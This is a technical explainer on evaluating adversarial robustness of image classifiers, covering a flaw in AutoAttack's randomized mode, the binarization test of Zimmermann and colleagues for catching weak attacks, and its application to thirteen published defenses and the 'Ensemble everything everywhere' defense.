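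On the ensemble, the warnings lead users to a weaker evaluation. AutoAttack's standard version detects the randomness and recommends the rand version, which omits Square, the only attack in the suite that doesn't need gradients. Users who switch therefore lose the only check that compares gradient attacks with another kind of attack. The rand version's two attacks leave the ensemble with 92.4% accuracy. EoT can't expose the problem because it only averages out noise in the gradients, and each individual model's gradients are already misleading.

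Restoring Square would have helped only a little. The extra 1.6-point drop exceeds the 0.2-point threshold, so it would have triggered the rule. But that drop is only eight images out of 500, and a randomized model may get a few more images wrong simply because it is queried again. The best clue was the 90.8% score, which should have looked wrong for a lightly trained ensemble. Even in April 2026, the highest AutoAttack score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard was only 75.28%.

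Checks outside AutoAttack would have caught the masking. Boytsov and colleagues plotted accuracy against the perturbation bound and found that the accuracy of the models with front ends stayed above zero even when the attack could change every pixel by the full brightness range. This is the unbounded check listed by Athalye and colleagues.

Randomness alone was not the cause, since the rand version of AutoAttack can work well on a random model whose gradients are sound. Boytsov and colleagues also built random ensembles from three different architectures, with adversarial training and no front ends. PGD without averaging left these ensembles with about 65% accuracy, but AutoAttack left them with only 29% to 47%, slightly below the average accuracy of the individual models under PGD.

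### Judging a random model by one answer

The rand version has another fault, which affects random models even when their gradients are usable. DiffPure's developers noticed that it sometimes left their diffusion purifier with higher accuracy than the standard version did, although it was designed for random defenses like this one. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traces the problem to AutoAttack's test for success, which runs the model only once on the changed image. If the answer is wrong, AutoAttack keeps that image and stops attacking the original.

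Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose one attack finds a changed image that fools a random model 30% of the time, and the next attack would find one that fools it 90% of the time. There are three possible outcomes:

- With probability 30%, the first image happens to fool the model when AutoAttack tests it. AutoAttack keeps this weak image, which the model will classify correctly 70% of the time.
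- With probability 63%, the first image fails its test and the second passes. AutoAttack keeps the strong image, which the model will classify correctly 10% of the time.
- With probability 7%, both fail. AutoAttack returns the clean image, which the model will classify correctly every time in this example.

If the evaluator reruns the model on the returned images, the model's expected accuracy is 0.30 × 70% + 0.63 × 10% + 0.07 × 100%, or about 34%. Keeping the strongest image every time would have given 10%. AutoAttack's own running tally would be too low, at 7%, because it counts only the cases where both attacks failed.

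Before attacking, AutoAttack runs the model on the clean images and drops those the model misclassifies. A randomized model can also misclassify an easy image by chance at this stage, in which case AutoAttack returns the image unchanged without attacking it.

The correction runs the model 20 times on each candidate image and keeps the candidate with the lowest accuracy. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* compares both versions with 20-step PGD, using ten noise draws per step, on three purifiers for CIFAR-10. DDPM and DDIM are two standard ways to run a diffusion model, and DDIM adds no noise during denoising. The figures are for the L∞ norm.

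| Purifier | Original rand version | Corrected rand version | PGD with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
| DDPM | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| DDIM | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

The correction lowers accuracy by 6 to 11 points. Because accuracy falls, the original figures presumably come from running the models again on the returned images, as in the 34% example. When the attacks limit the overall (L2) size of the change instead, the correction lowers accuracy by 5.5 points for DiffPure, 0.6 for DDPM and 6.5 for DDIM. The bug probably doesn't explain everything the DiffPure developers saw, because the standard version, unlike the rand version, includes FAB and Square.

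The corrected suite took nearly 25 hours on the DDPM purifier, five times as long as PGD with EoT, for similar results. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) had already recommended PGD with EoT over AutoAttack for these defenses. It found that PGD generally succeeded more often, and that its advantage grew with the number of noising steps in the purifier.

Even the corrected figure for DiffPure is probably about ten points too high. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports 46.84% when the attacker computes gradients through a surrogate of the purification process that takes less compute, close to what Du and colleagues later found with exact gradients. Checking each candidate 20 times helps AutoAttack choose better among the images its attacks have found, but it doesn't help if none of those images is a strong adversarial example.

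The paper that identified the bug included corrected code, but the official project may not have adopted it. When Ecosyste.ms checked the project in September 2025, its latest update was from May 2024. Anyone evaluating a randomized defense with AutoAttack should check which version they have, and should run the model many times on each image the attack returns before reporting an accuracy.

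## Planting an adversarial example: how the binarization test works

The checks described so far are passive, but in the binarization test of Zimmermann and colleagues, the evaluator actively plants an adversarial example in a modified copy of the defense and sees whether the attack finds it. The copy keeps most of the defense, so the attack has to overcome most of the obstacles from the original evaluation.

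### A unit test for attacks

A unit test checks one component of a program by comparing its output on a chosen input with the known correct output. A robustness evaluation normally has no inputs with known answers, because nobody knows which images have an adversarial example within the bound. Planting an adversarial example creates such an input.

Zimmermann and colleagues liken a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to an error in it, without showing that the theorem is false. Critics of a defense usually have to build an attack that breaks it, which takes far more work. If the evaluation fails a unit test, they can reject it without such an attack, and the developers then have to produce a better evaluation.

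The test uses only the attack's final result, so it also works for attacks that don't compute gradients. Most of the indicators that Pintor and colleagues defined need a record of gradients or losses.

Shan and colleagues had already planted weaknesses in models as a defense. This "honeypot" was meant to lure attacks toward adversarial examples that a detector could recognize. Other researchers broke that defense, but a planted weakness is still useful for testing attacks.

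### Building the modified model

Most image classifiers consist of a feature extractor, written f*, and a linear readout. The feature extractor is every layer except the last. In a typical ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, it turns the 3,072 pixel values of an image into 512 features, and the readout turns these into ten logits. The binarization test keeps the feature extractor, so that the modified model behaves as much like the original as possible, and replaces the readout with one that has only two classes. The evaluator repeats these steps for each test image x:

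1. **Sample inner points.** Draw random images from a slightly smaller ball around x, with radius ξε, where ξ is below 1. Add x itself to this group.
2. **Sample boundary points.** Draw one or more images at a distance of exactly ε from x. These are the planted adversarial examples.
3. **Compute features.** Run all these images through f*.
4. **Train a readout.** Fit a linear classifier g that puts the inner points in class 0 and the boundary points in class 1.
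5. **Check the separation.** If g gets even one of these points wrong, skip the image.
6. **Adjust the readout.** Shift its decision boundary to set the difficulty, and rescale its logits to the range of the original model's.
7. **Run the original attack.** Attack the combined model h(x) = g(f*(x)), starting from x, and record whether the attack finds an image in the ε-ball that h puts in class 1.
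8. **Sample at random.** Record whether random images from the ε-ball include one that h puts in class 1.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the random attack success rate (R-ASR) is the share on which random sampling succeeds. Every image gets its own readout, so testing an attack on 512 images means training 512 small classifiers.

The two classes don't correspond to different kinds of object. If x is a photograph of a cat, class 0 contains the photograph and copies with mild noise, and class 1 contains a copy with somewhat stronger noise, but a person would call all of them cats.

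The logits need rescaling because some attacks fail when logits are very large or very small, as PGD did on the ballot classifiers. A new readout might produce logits of moderate size, so the attack would pass the test but still fail on the original model. Zimmermann and colleagues multiply the readout's weights by a constant to prevent this. Multiplying the bias by the same constant keeps every decision the same.

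Some attacks, including parts of AutoAttack, need changes before they can run on two classes. Each change makes the tested attack a little less like the original, so Zimmermann and colleagues tried to alter the code as little as possible.

### Why an adversarial example must exist

The separation check guarantees that an adversarial example exists. The clean image x is one of the inner points, so h puts it in class 0. The planted image is at distance ε from x, and h puts it in class 1. The planted image is therefore an adversarial example for h regardless of the feature extractor, and an attack that finds none has missed at least this one.

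The planted image must also have valid pixel values. A pixel with a brightness of 3/255 can't get darker by 8/255, so an implementation should clip the planted image to the valid range before training the readout. Otherwise an attack that respects the range could never reach the planted point.

The check fails if no linear readout can separate the two groups. This happens when the feature extractor gives the planted image the same features as an inner point, or when the planted features lie among the inner ones with no straight boundary between them. The evaluator has to skip such an image because an adversarial example is no longer guaranteed to exist, so a failed attack would not show that the attack is weak.

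Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip only a few images, all on mixup inference, a defense that mixes each input with other randomly chosen images before classifying it. They attribute the skips to the defense's randomness. Randomness also weakens the guarantee for images that pass the check, because the planted image's features change with every draw, so the readout may classify it correctly during training and incorrectly when the attack reaches it. For a randomized defense, the evaluator should therefore run the planted image through h many times and confirm that h usually classifies it as class 1.

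### A two-dimensional example

The test can be illustrated in two dimensions with an "image" that has two values, x₁ and x₂, which are also its features. Let the clean image be (0, 0) and ε be 1, so the ε-ball is a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. The inner points lie in a smaller square that reaches almost to 0.95, and the planted point is the corner (1, 1).

The readout can add the two values and compare the sum with a threshold t:

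h(x) = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > t, and 0 otherwise

The sum is 2 at the planted point and less than 1.9 at every inner point, so any threshold from 1.9 up to just below 2 separates them. Setting t = 1.9999 makes the test hard. The gradient of the sum is (1, 1) everywhere, so an attack that takes sign-gradient steps of 0.1 moves diagonally toward the planted corner. An attack stopped after five steps fails because it has only reached (0.5, 0.5), where the sum is 1. With ten steps, it reaches (1, 1) and succeeds.

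Random sampling succeeds one time in four if it draws only corners of the square, but does far worse if it draws points uniformly from the whole square. The points with a sum above 1.9999 form a triangle at one corner that takes up about one part in 800 million of the square.

Now suppose the feature extractor rounds each value to the nearest tenth. Inner points round to at most 0.9, so their sums are at most 1.8. The planted point still has a sum of 2, so the same readout works. But the derivative of rounding is zero, so the attack never leaves the origin. The attack needs BPDA, which here means computing the gradient as if the rounding were not there.

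| Search | Unrounded features | Rounded features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 gradient steps | Fails at (0.5, 0.5) | Fails at (0, 0) |
| 10 gradient steps | Succeeds at (1, 1) | Fails at (0, 0) |
| 10 gradient steps with BPDA | Not needed | Succeeds at (1, 1) |
| One uniform sample | Succeeds 1 time in 800 million | Succeeds 1 time in 1,600 |
| One random corner | Succeeds 1 time in 4 | Succeeds 1 time in 4 |

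Rounding makes the task much easier for uniform sampling, because every point with both values above 0.95 now rounds to the planted corner. It also makes the task impossible for the plain gradient attack. Gradient masking has the same effect in real defenses.

The test gives the same result, a failure, for two different faults. The five-step attack needs more steps, while the attack on rounded features would fail with any number of steps. Indicators computed from the run can distinguish them. I4 would fire on the five-step attack because the attack was still making progress when it stopped, and I1 would fire on the rounded features because the gradient is zero.

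Rounding to whole numbers would stop the test altogether. An inner point such as (0.8, 0.7) would round to (1, 1), the same as the planted point, and the evaluator would have to skip the image.

### Comparing the attack with random sampling

The planted problem may be so easy that even a bad attack solves it, and R-ASR measures how easy it is. Zimmermann and colleagues define it using about as many random samples as the attack makes queries, so a 100-step PGD attack would be compared with 100 samples. In their experiments they used 400 samples per image, 200 drawn uniformly from the ball and 200 from its corners.

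They added the corners because this raised R-ASR significantly, making it a more realistic measure of the difficulty. In the two-dimensional example, ten random corners would succeed 94% of the time but ten uniform samples would almost certainly fail, so uniform sampling alone makes this easy test look extremely hard.

A real image with 3,072 pixel values has 2³⁰⁷² corners, too many to find the planted one by luck, but another corner may work just as well. At a bound of 8/255, a corner changes every pixel by 8/255, whereas an inner point changes pixels by about 4.4/255 on average (root mean square). A readout that only detects strong noise can therefore separate the two groups, and it would also put most other corners in class 1. This probably explains why sampling corners raised R-ASR so much.

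Some invented results show how to read the two numbers together:

| Test score | R-ASR | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.03 | The attack passes a demanding test |
| 0.60 | 0.03 | The attack misses many solutions |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | The attack does worse than guessing |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | The test is too easy to be informative |

Zimmermann and colleagues write that a score not much above R-ASR is strong evidence of a poor attack. That is right for the attack that scores 0.40 but too harsh for the one that scores 0.99, because even a perfect attack could beat random sampling by only ten points in that case. The evaluator should then make the test harder and run it again.

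The test's pass mark is 0.95. Every task has a solution, so a perfect attack would score 1, and an attack can miss up to 25 of 512 images and still pass. With that many images, the standard error of a score near 0.95 is about one percentage point. With 50 images it would be about three points, and a score of 0.92 would be weak evidence of whether the attack's true success rate is above or below the mark.

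### Setting the difficulty

An evaluator can change the difficulty in several ways, and the two-dimensional example shows how each one works. Its difficulty depends mostly on the threshold t, which determines how much of the square counts as adversarial:

| Threshold | Share of the square in class 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8 |
| 1.95 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 1.9999 | 1 in 800 million |

**More inner points make the test harder.** If the clean image were the only inner point, a threshold of 1 would be halfway between the groups. With many inner points, some are close to (0.95, 0.95), and the halfway threshold rises to about 1.95. In a real network, the readout must keep every inner point in class 0, so each extra point leaves less room for accidental solutions.

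**More planted points make the test easier.** If the evaluator plants both (1, 1) and (1, −1), the readout has to put the whole right-hand edge of the square in class 1, so half of all corners are successful attacks. Adding planted points can also make the two classes impossible to separate. If the planted points were (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the clean image would lie exactly between them, and no straight boundary could put both in class 1 and the clean image in class 0.

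Lowering ξ shrinks the region of inner points, which widens the gap between the groups and makes them easier to separate. More images then pass the separation check, but the inner points provide less information to the readout about where class 0 should end.

Planting the adversarial example at a corner of the L∞ ball makes the test harder. The ball is a box, and a point is on its boundary if at least one pixel is at its limit. At a corner, every pixel is at its limit, so the attack has to get more pixels right.

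**A decision boundary closer to the planted point makes the test harder.** Many readouts separate the two groups perfectly, so training leaves the boundary's exact position partly open. After training, Zimmermann and colleagues shifted the readout's bias according to a number κ (kappa) between 0 and 1. At κ = 0 the boundary touches the closest inner point, and at κ = 1 it touches the planted one. They used κ = 0.999, which in the example gives t = 1.9 + 0.999 × 0.1 = 1.9999.

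Their description of κ contradicts itself, which matters to anyone implementing the test from the paper. They define κ as the distance from the planted point to the decision boundary, relative to the distance from the planted point to the closest inner point. Under that definition, κ = 0.999 would put the threshold at 1.9001, nearly the easiest setting. But they also note that a larger κ moves the boundary closer to the planted point, and only this second description fits their aim of a hard test.

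They illustrated the effect of κ on a defense by Mustafa and colleagues, which trains a network to keep the features of different classes far apart. They compared three attacks whose strength was known from the accuracy each left on the original defense, which was 32.32% for the developers' own PGD attack, 8.16% for APGD and 0.71% for FAB. As the decision boundary moved closer to the planted point, R-ASR and the scores of PGD and APGD fell, while FAB kept a perfect score. An easy test would have hidden this difference. The result is encouraging evidence that the planted task resembles the real one, although it comes from a single defense.

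A test can also be too hard. Suppose a programmer limits the attack in the two-dimensional example to 0.999 instead of 1, so that rounding errors never push it over the bound. The attack can then get no further than (0.999, 0.999), where the sum is 1.998, so it fails the test at t = 1.9999. This failure is a false alarm, because the safety margin would hardly matter in a real evaluation. At κ = 0.9, the threshold is 1.99 and the attack passes.

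The test adds to this risk by always planting adversarial examples at the edge of the ball. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was most likely to miss adversarial examples near the edge. The original model may have many adversarial examples that are easier to find, so a good attack can fail a hard version of the test and still measure that model's robustness well.

Because Zimmermann and colleagues regard a miss as worse than a false alarm, their procedure starts hard and eases off:

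1. Start with the hardest version of the test that the available computing power allows.
2. Make it easier until the attack's score is nearly perfect.
3. If no version gives a nearly perfect score, the attack has failed.
4. Otherwise, compare the score with R-ASR on the same version. The attack passes only if the gap is large.

Adjusting a test until the attack passes would normally be a way to cheat. The comparison with R-ASR helps prevent this, because a test that is easy enough for a bad attack will often be easy for random sampling too. The protection isn't complete, since an attack can be better than random sampling and still be poor. Developers who follow this procedure should report the final settings and R-ASR along with the score.

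In their own experiments, Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the difficulty until R-ASR was not too high, and used nearly the same settings for every defense. This is safer when comparing attacks, because the settings don't depend on the score of the attack under test.

### Settings and cost

The published experiments covered thirteen defenses and flagged the original evaluations of eleven. These are the settings:

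| Setting | Usual value | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 512 random CIFAR-10 test images | None |
| Perturbation bound | 8/255 | 0.01 for the honeypot defense |
| Inner points | 999, plus the clean image | 9,999 for Feature Scatter |
| Boundary points | 1, at a corner | 10 for adversarial interpolation training |
| Radius of the inner region | 0.95ε | None |
| κ | 0.999 | None |
| Random samples for R-ASR | 200 uniform and 200 corners | None |
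| Pass mark | 0.95 | None |

The paper's main text uses ξ for the relative radius of the inner region and η for the distance of some additional reference images that the test for detectors uses. The appendix swaps the two symbols and gives η as 0.05 and ξ as 1.75. It also describes the 0.05 as the gap between the inner region and the boundary, so the settings in the main text's notation are ξ = 0.95 and η = 1.75. A reader who only swapped the symbols back would set ξ to 0.05, and the inner points would then be almost identical to the clean image.

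All the experiments together took about 2,500 GPU hours on NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti cards. Zimmermann and colleagues tested an original and an improved attack on each defense, for 26 evaluations in all, so each evaluation took just under 100 hours on average. Building the modified models probably took little of that time. It requires about 1,000 runs of the feature extractor per image, so 512 images require about as many runs as classifying CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images ten times. The attack usually takes much longer, especially if it uses EoT or the defense is slow. Testing an attack on 512 images takes roughly as much compute as running it on 512 more images in the original evaluation, so anyone who could run that evaluation can also run the test.

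Zimmermann and colleagues have published a reference implementation and code for their case studies. The implementation is a better starting point than the paper's formulas because of the problems with their notation.

### Ensembles and class prototypes

The basic test assumes that the classifier ends in one linear layer. If it ends in something else, the evaluator should keep that final component and retrain it for two classes. Otherwise the test would remove part of the defense that the attack is supposed to overcome.

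One of the thirteen defenses, by Verma and Swami, combines the outputs of several readouts. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a set of two-class readouts for it and combined their outputs too.

Another defense, by Pang and colleagues, assigns each class a fixed point in feature space, called a prototype. The network maps an image to a point in the same space and assigns it the class of the nearest prototype. For the test, Zimmermann and colleagues picked two of the prototypes, one for the inner points and one for the planted point, then retrained only the linear layer that maps features into the prototypes' space. The model still classifies by distance to a prototype, so the attack optimizes the same kind of loss as before.

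In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) applied the test to a more complicated ensemble. That defense makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, classifies them using features from several layers and combines the results. Zhang and colleagues reduced the model to two classes and always attacked from class 0 toward class 1. They advise setting the bias so that random search doesn't trivially succeed. The original attack solved only 60% of the planted tasks, so they built a stronger one.

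A good attack can miss some planted examples if the test is hard enough, so they overstate what one miss proves when they write that an attack must be too weak if it misses the planted example for any image. But a score of 60% is too far below the pass mark to be explained by a few unlucky images.

Their experience also shows why the evaluator should measure the distance of every image an attack returns. A bug in an early version of their own attack let it make changes ten times larger than the bound. Such an attack could easily pass the binarization test by leaving the ε-ball, unless the test rejects images outside it. Zhang and colleagues now save the final images and use a separate program to check them against the original defense.

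### Defenses that detect attacks

Some defenses add a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack on such a defense succeeds only if the classifier gets the image wrong and the detector accepts it. The test has to plant an image that meets both conditions.

In what Zimmermann and colleagues call the regular test, the evaluator leaves the detector unchanged, draws boundary points until the detector accepts one, and plants that point. If the detector rejects 90% of boundary points, this takes ten draws on average.

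Some attacks on detectors also need a reference image. A feature-matching attack, for example, changes an image until its internal features resemble those of a normal image from another class, so that the detector doesn't flag it. The modified model has no normal images in class 1, so the evaluator creates some by taking random images at a distance of 1.75ε from the clean one, which the detector also accepts, and training the readout to put them in class 1. These images lie outside the ε-ball, so the attack can use them as references but can't return them as solutions.

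The regular test may pass an attack that ignores the detector completely. The developers tuned the detector for the original classes, so it may hardly ever reject an image in the new two-class task. Many evaluations of detectors have made the mistake of using attacks that ignore them.

The inverted test closes the loophole by reversing the detector's decisions, so the modified defense accepts only images that the original detector would have rejected. The evaluator plants a boundary point that the original detector rejects, and the attack has to find an image in class 1 that the original detector also rejects. Any detector that works at all must reject some adversarial examples, so such images should exist.

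An attack that ignores the detector can't do well on both tests. Suppose the attack always reaches class 1, and the detector flags 10% of the images it returns. The attack would score 0.90 on the regular test and 0.10 on the inverted one. If the detector flagged half of the images, the attack would score 0.50 on both. The two scores add up to at most about 1, so they can't both reach 0.95. The sum is only approximate because the two tests plant different images and therefore train different readouts.

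ML-LOO, a defense by Yang and colleagues, is a real example of this. It looks for unusual patterns in how much each part of the input contributes to the model's answer. The original attack on it ignored the detector and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one, which add up to 0.89. Zimmermann and colleagues judge each attack on a detector by the lower of its two scores, here 0.26. Their own attack, which uses feature matching to avoid detection, scored 0.99.

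The pseudocode for these tests contains a slip, though the written description is correct. The pseudocode defines the detector's output as 1 for a flagged image, but in the regular test it plants images for which the detector outputs 1. Anyone who copied this literally would plant an image that the defense rejects, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Where the test needs replacing

A nearest-neighbor classifier has no readout to retrain. It stores labeled examples and gives a new image the most common label among the closest ones. An evaluator could replace the stored examples with the inner and boundary points, but a single planted point would work only if the classifier uses one neighbor. If it uses five, the other four would probably all be inner points, and the classifier would give the planted point their label. The evaluator would then have to plant several points close together.

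The test is even harder to apply to generative classifiers, which model what the images in each class look like and choose the class that makes a given image most likely. A two-class version might need a new generative model for every test image, and Zimmermann and colleagues think the test may be impossible for some of these designs. They advise developers of unusual defenses to design their own active tests.

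Even for an ordinary classifier, the test can't detect problems in the part of the model it replaces. If the original readout masks gradients in a way that rescaling the logits doesn't reproduce, the attack will pass the test and still fail on the real defense. The planted task also differs from the real one. In the test, the attack has to get past a new readout that separates weak noise from strong noise, while on the original model it has to change the prediction from, say, cat to dog. An attack might be good at one and bad at the other.

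Like any unit test, the binarization test can pass even when the surrounding program uses the tested component incorrectly. For example, an evaluator who gives a sound attack the wrong labels will get the wrong robust accuracy, but the test will not detect the error because the modified model always classifies the clean image correctly.

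## What the binarization test caught and missed

Zimmermann and colleagues tried the test on thirteen published defenses. Other researchers had already broken eleven, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two, which showed that all thirteen original evaluations were flawed. They ran the test twice on each defense, once with the attack from the defense's own paper and once with a stronger attack that had broken it. An attack passed if it solved at least 95% of the planted tasks.

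| Defense | Design | Original attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Linear readout | Fails | Passes |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Linear readout | Fails | Passes |
| Sarkar and colleagues' teacher-guided training | Linear readout | Fails | Passes |
| Mustafa and colleagues' separated features | Linear readout | Fails | Fails |
| Mixup inference | Linear readout | Fails | Fails |
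| Adversarial interpolation training | Linear readout | Fails | Fails |
| EMPIR | Linear readout | Passes | Passes |
| Feature Scatter | Linear readout | Passes | Passes |
| Verma and Swami's ensemble of readouts | Other readout | Fails | Passes |
| Pang and colleagues' class prototypes | Other readout | Fails | Passes |
| Roth and colleagues' statistical test | Detector | Fails | Passes |
| Honeypot | Detector | Fails | Fails |
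| ML-LOO | Detector | Fails | Passes |

The test flagged eleven of the thirteen flawed evaluations, or 85%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 58% to 96%. The thirteen are also not a random sample of defense papers. According to the paper's abstract, stronger attacks pass the test on the eleven flagged defenses, but the detailed results show this for only seven.

### Two new breaks

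The two defenses that nobody had broken provide the best evidence for the test, because nobody yet knew that their evaluations were wrong.

Sarkar and colleagues trained a network with guidance from a teacher model and reported a robust accuracy of 60.15%. Their attack scored 0.04 on the binarization test, solving only about 20 of the 512 planted tasks. That low score led Zimmermann and colleagues to examine the evaluation code, where they found a mistake in how it handled batch normalization.

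A batch-normalization layer rescales each internal value by subtracting a mean and dividing by a measure of spread. During training, it computes both from the current batch of images. At test time, it should use fixed averages stored during training. Sarkar and colleagues' code did not freeze these statistics, so the model behaved differently under attack. Suppose the stored mean for a unit is 2, the spread is 1, and an attack raises the unit's value to 5 in every image of a batch. The layer outputs 3 with frozen statistics, but with the batch's own mean of 5 it outputs 0, which removes the attack's effect on that unit.

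Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack's score rose to 1.0, and the defense's robust accuracy fell to at most 1%. They report only the combined effect, so it is unclear how much the extra steps contributed.

The binarization test could expose this bug because it keeps the feature extractor, including its normalization layers, and runs the original attack code almost unchanged. AutoAttack's check for random outputs might well have missed it, because a normalization layer that uses batch statistics gives the same output each time it receives the same batch.

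The other newly broken defense was ML-LOO. The original attack on it ignored the detector, so it scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A detector can appear almost perfect against attacks that don't try to evade it, and ML-LOO's reported robust accuracy was 99%.

Zimmermann and colleagues set the detector to reject 5% of clean images and built a PGD attack that combines the classifier's loss with feature matching. This attack scored 0.99 on the test and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

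The test exposed both faults, although they have little in common. A careful reader of the code could have found either one without the test, but would have had to suspect each separately.

### Two flawed evaluations that passed

EMPIR, a defense by Sen and colleagues, combines networks that compute at different levels of numerical precision. The attack in its evaluation worked correctly and got a perfect score on the binarization test, but the evaluation code gave it the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones. The attack therefore moved each image away from the predicted class, which sometimes corrected the model's mistake if it had misclassified the clean image.

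Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly, and the attack fools it on 75 of those. On the other 20 images, the attack pushes the model away from its wrong answer, and 10 of them end up in the right class. The evaluation then reports a robust accuracy of 15%, although only 5 images withstood the attack. This fault can inflate robust accuracy by at most the share of clean images the model gets wrong, here 20 percentage points.

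The test can't detect this error, because the modified model always classifies the clean image correctly. The evaluation code could prevent it by counting an image as robust only when the model also classifies the clean version correctly, as the definition of robust accuracy requires. The 10 corrected images would then be excluded, and the result would be 5%.

The test also passed the original evaluation of Feature Scatter, but the planted tasks were too easy. R-ASR stayed above 0.75 even with 9,999 inner points instead of the usual 999, so a perfect attack could beat random sampling by less than 25 percentage points. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that far more inner points might make the test hard enough.

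They count this result as a miss, but "inconclusive" would be more accurate. Under their own procedure, evaluators should compare the score with R-ASR, which would show that passing meant little. EMPIR is more worrying because its test results show no sign of a problem. Passive measures did better on Feature Scatter. Its FGSM–PGD similarity placed it among the masked networks in Gomes's analysis, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy far below the PGD figure.

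### Stronger attacks that failed

Four of the stronger attacks broke the defenses they targeted but still failed the test, although they scored higher than the original attacks. This can happen because a vulnerable model may have many adversarial examples around each image, while in a hard version of the test the planted example may be almost the only one.

Such a failure can be informative, as it was for the defense by Mustafa and colleagues. The stronger attack in the trial came from AutoAttack and was not adapted to the defense. It was probably APGD, which did worse than FAB on this defense in both the test and the ordinary evaluation. APGD's low test score therefore correctly indicated that a better attack existed, although APGD had already shown that the defense was broken.

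Adversarial interpolation training is a similar case, since the stronger attack against it was also a part of AutoAttack, used without adapting it to the defense. The attack on mixup inference came from Tramèr and colleagues, who had noted that it could be improved. But mixup inference is randomized, which weakens the test's guarantee, so some of the failures may not have been caused by a weak attack. For the honeypot defense, Zimmermann and colleagues take the imperfect score as a hint that someone could still find a more powerful attack.

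A failed binarization test undermines evidence that a defense is robust, but not evidence that it is broken. An adversarial example is valid even if the attack that found it fails the test. If an attack leaves 8% accuracy and fails the test, robust accuracy is still at most 8%. If it leaves 60% accuracy and fails, robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 60%, so the result no longer supports a claim of robustness.

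The trial provides little evidence about false alarms. Every original evaluation in it was flawed, so a flag on one of them could not be false. Competent attacks on models known to be fairly robust, such as networks with ordinary adversarial training, would provide a better measure, but the trial included none. The four failures among the stronger attacks show that a useful attack can miss the 0.95 mark, but most of these failures probably reflect real weaknesses.

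Zimmermann and colleagues suggest on their project page that the test could have prevented the publication of eleven flawed defenses. This assumes that the developers would have run the test and that they or their reviewers would have acted on the result. A failed test would have shown the developers that their attacks needed improvement, and better attacks did exist in these eleven cases.

### The re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

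The binarization test was later applied to a defense that had attracted cautious enthusiasm. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 figure was comparable with the top three models at the time, and the CIFAR-100 figure was about five percentage points better than the best existing method.

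The defense makes copies of each image at four resolutions, from 32×32 pixels down to 4×4, and adds noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and color. A single network receives all the copies at once. A separate linear classifier predicts the class from each of several layers, because an attack that fools the final layer often leaves the earlier ones mostly unaffected.

A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest resulting value from all of that class's values. A class's final score is its k-th highest value across the layers, with k = 3 in the released code. The example below uses invented logits, three layers and k = 2. The image shows a cat, and an attack has fooled layer C.

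| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer B | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer C | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Mean of the logits | 3.3 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| CrossMax score | 0 | −1 | −4 |

The mean gives "car" because one very confident layer outweighs the other two, while CrossMax gives "cat". But raising layer C's logit for "car" further would not change any CrossMax score, so the gradient with respect to that logit is zero. The layer that supplies the second-highest value also changes as the image changes, which makes the gradient jump. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this and described it as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. CrossMax therefore makes the model harder to attack with gradients, whether or not it removes adversarial examples.

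Zhang and colleagues ran the binarization test on the original evaluation, which scored 60%, well below the pass mark. They also plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of the space around an image, with one axis pointing toward an adversarial example. The surface was full of spikes. When they fixed the defense's random choices, it became much smoother but still had a significant local minimum, where a gradient attack can get stuck. When they instead averaged the loss over many random draws, the overall shape became clearer and only small spikes remained.

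Zhang and colleagues used the plots to work out how to repair the attack. They first ran PGD on a version of the model that replaced CrossMax with a simple mean, then tested the resulting images on the full defense. Next they added EoT to average over the randomness, and finally they used more steps, up to 100 random draws per step and a different loss. The table shows the defense's accuracy under each version of the attack on 100 test images at 8/255, averaged over ten runs. It also includes an attack based on APGD, which uses the same replacement and EoT. The strongest form of this attack starts with a bound of 3ε, to find promising directions more easily, and shrinks the bound to ε during the run.

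| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version with a mean | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more steps and draws, and a new loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| APGD, strongest version | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best of PGD and APGD on each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Even plain PGD with 500 steps lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did, probably because the extra steps help with the noise. Of the changes to PGD, removing CrossMax while computing the attack lowered accuracy the most on both datasets. If CrossMax had been a real source of robustness, adversarial images made without it should have transferred poorly to the full defense.

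The two final attacks came from research groups that had started separately, and their results are within three points of each other. This makes it less likely that either has a serious undetected fault, although they share the main trick. (The first version of the paper had reported even lower accuracies because of a bug in its attack, and these are the corrected figures.)

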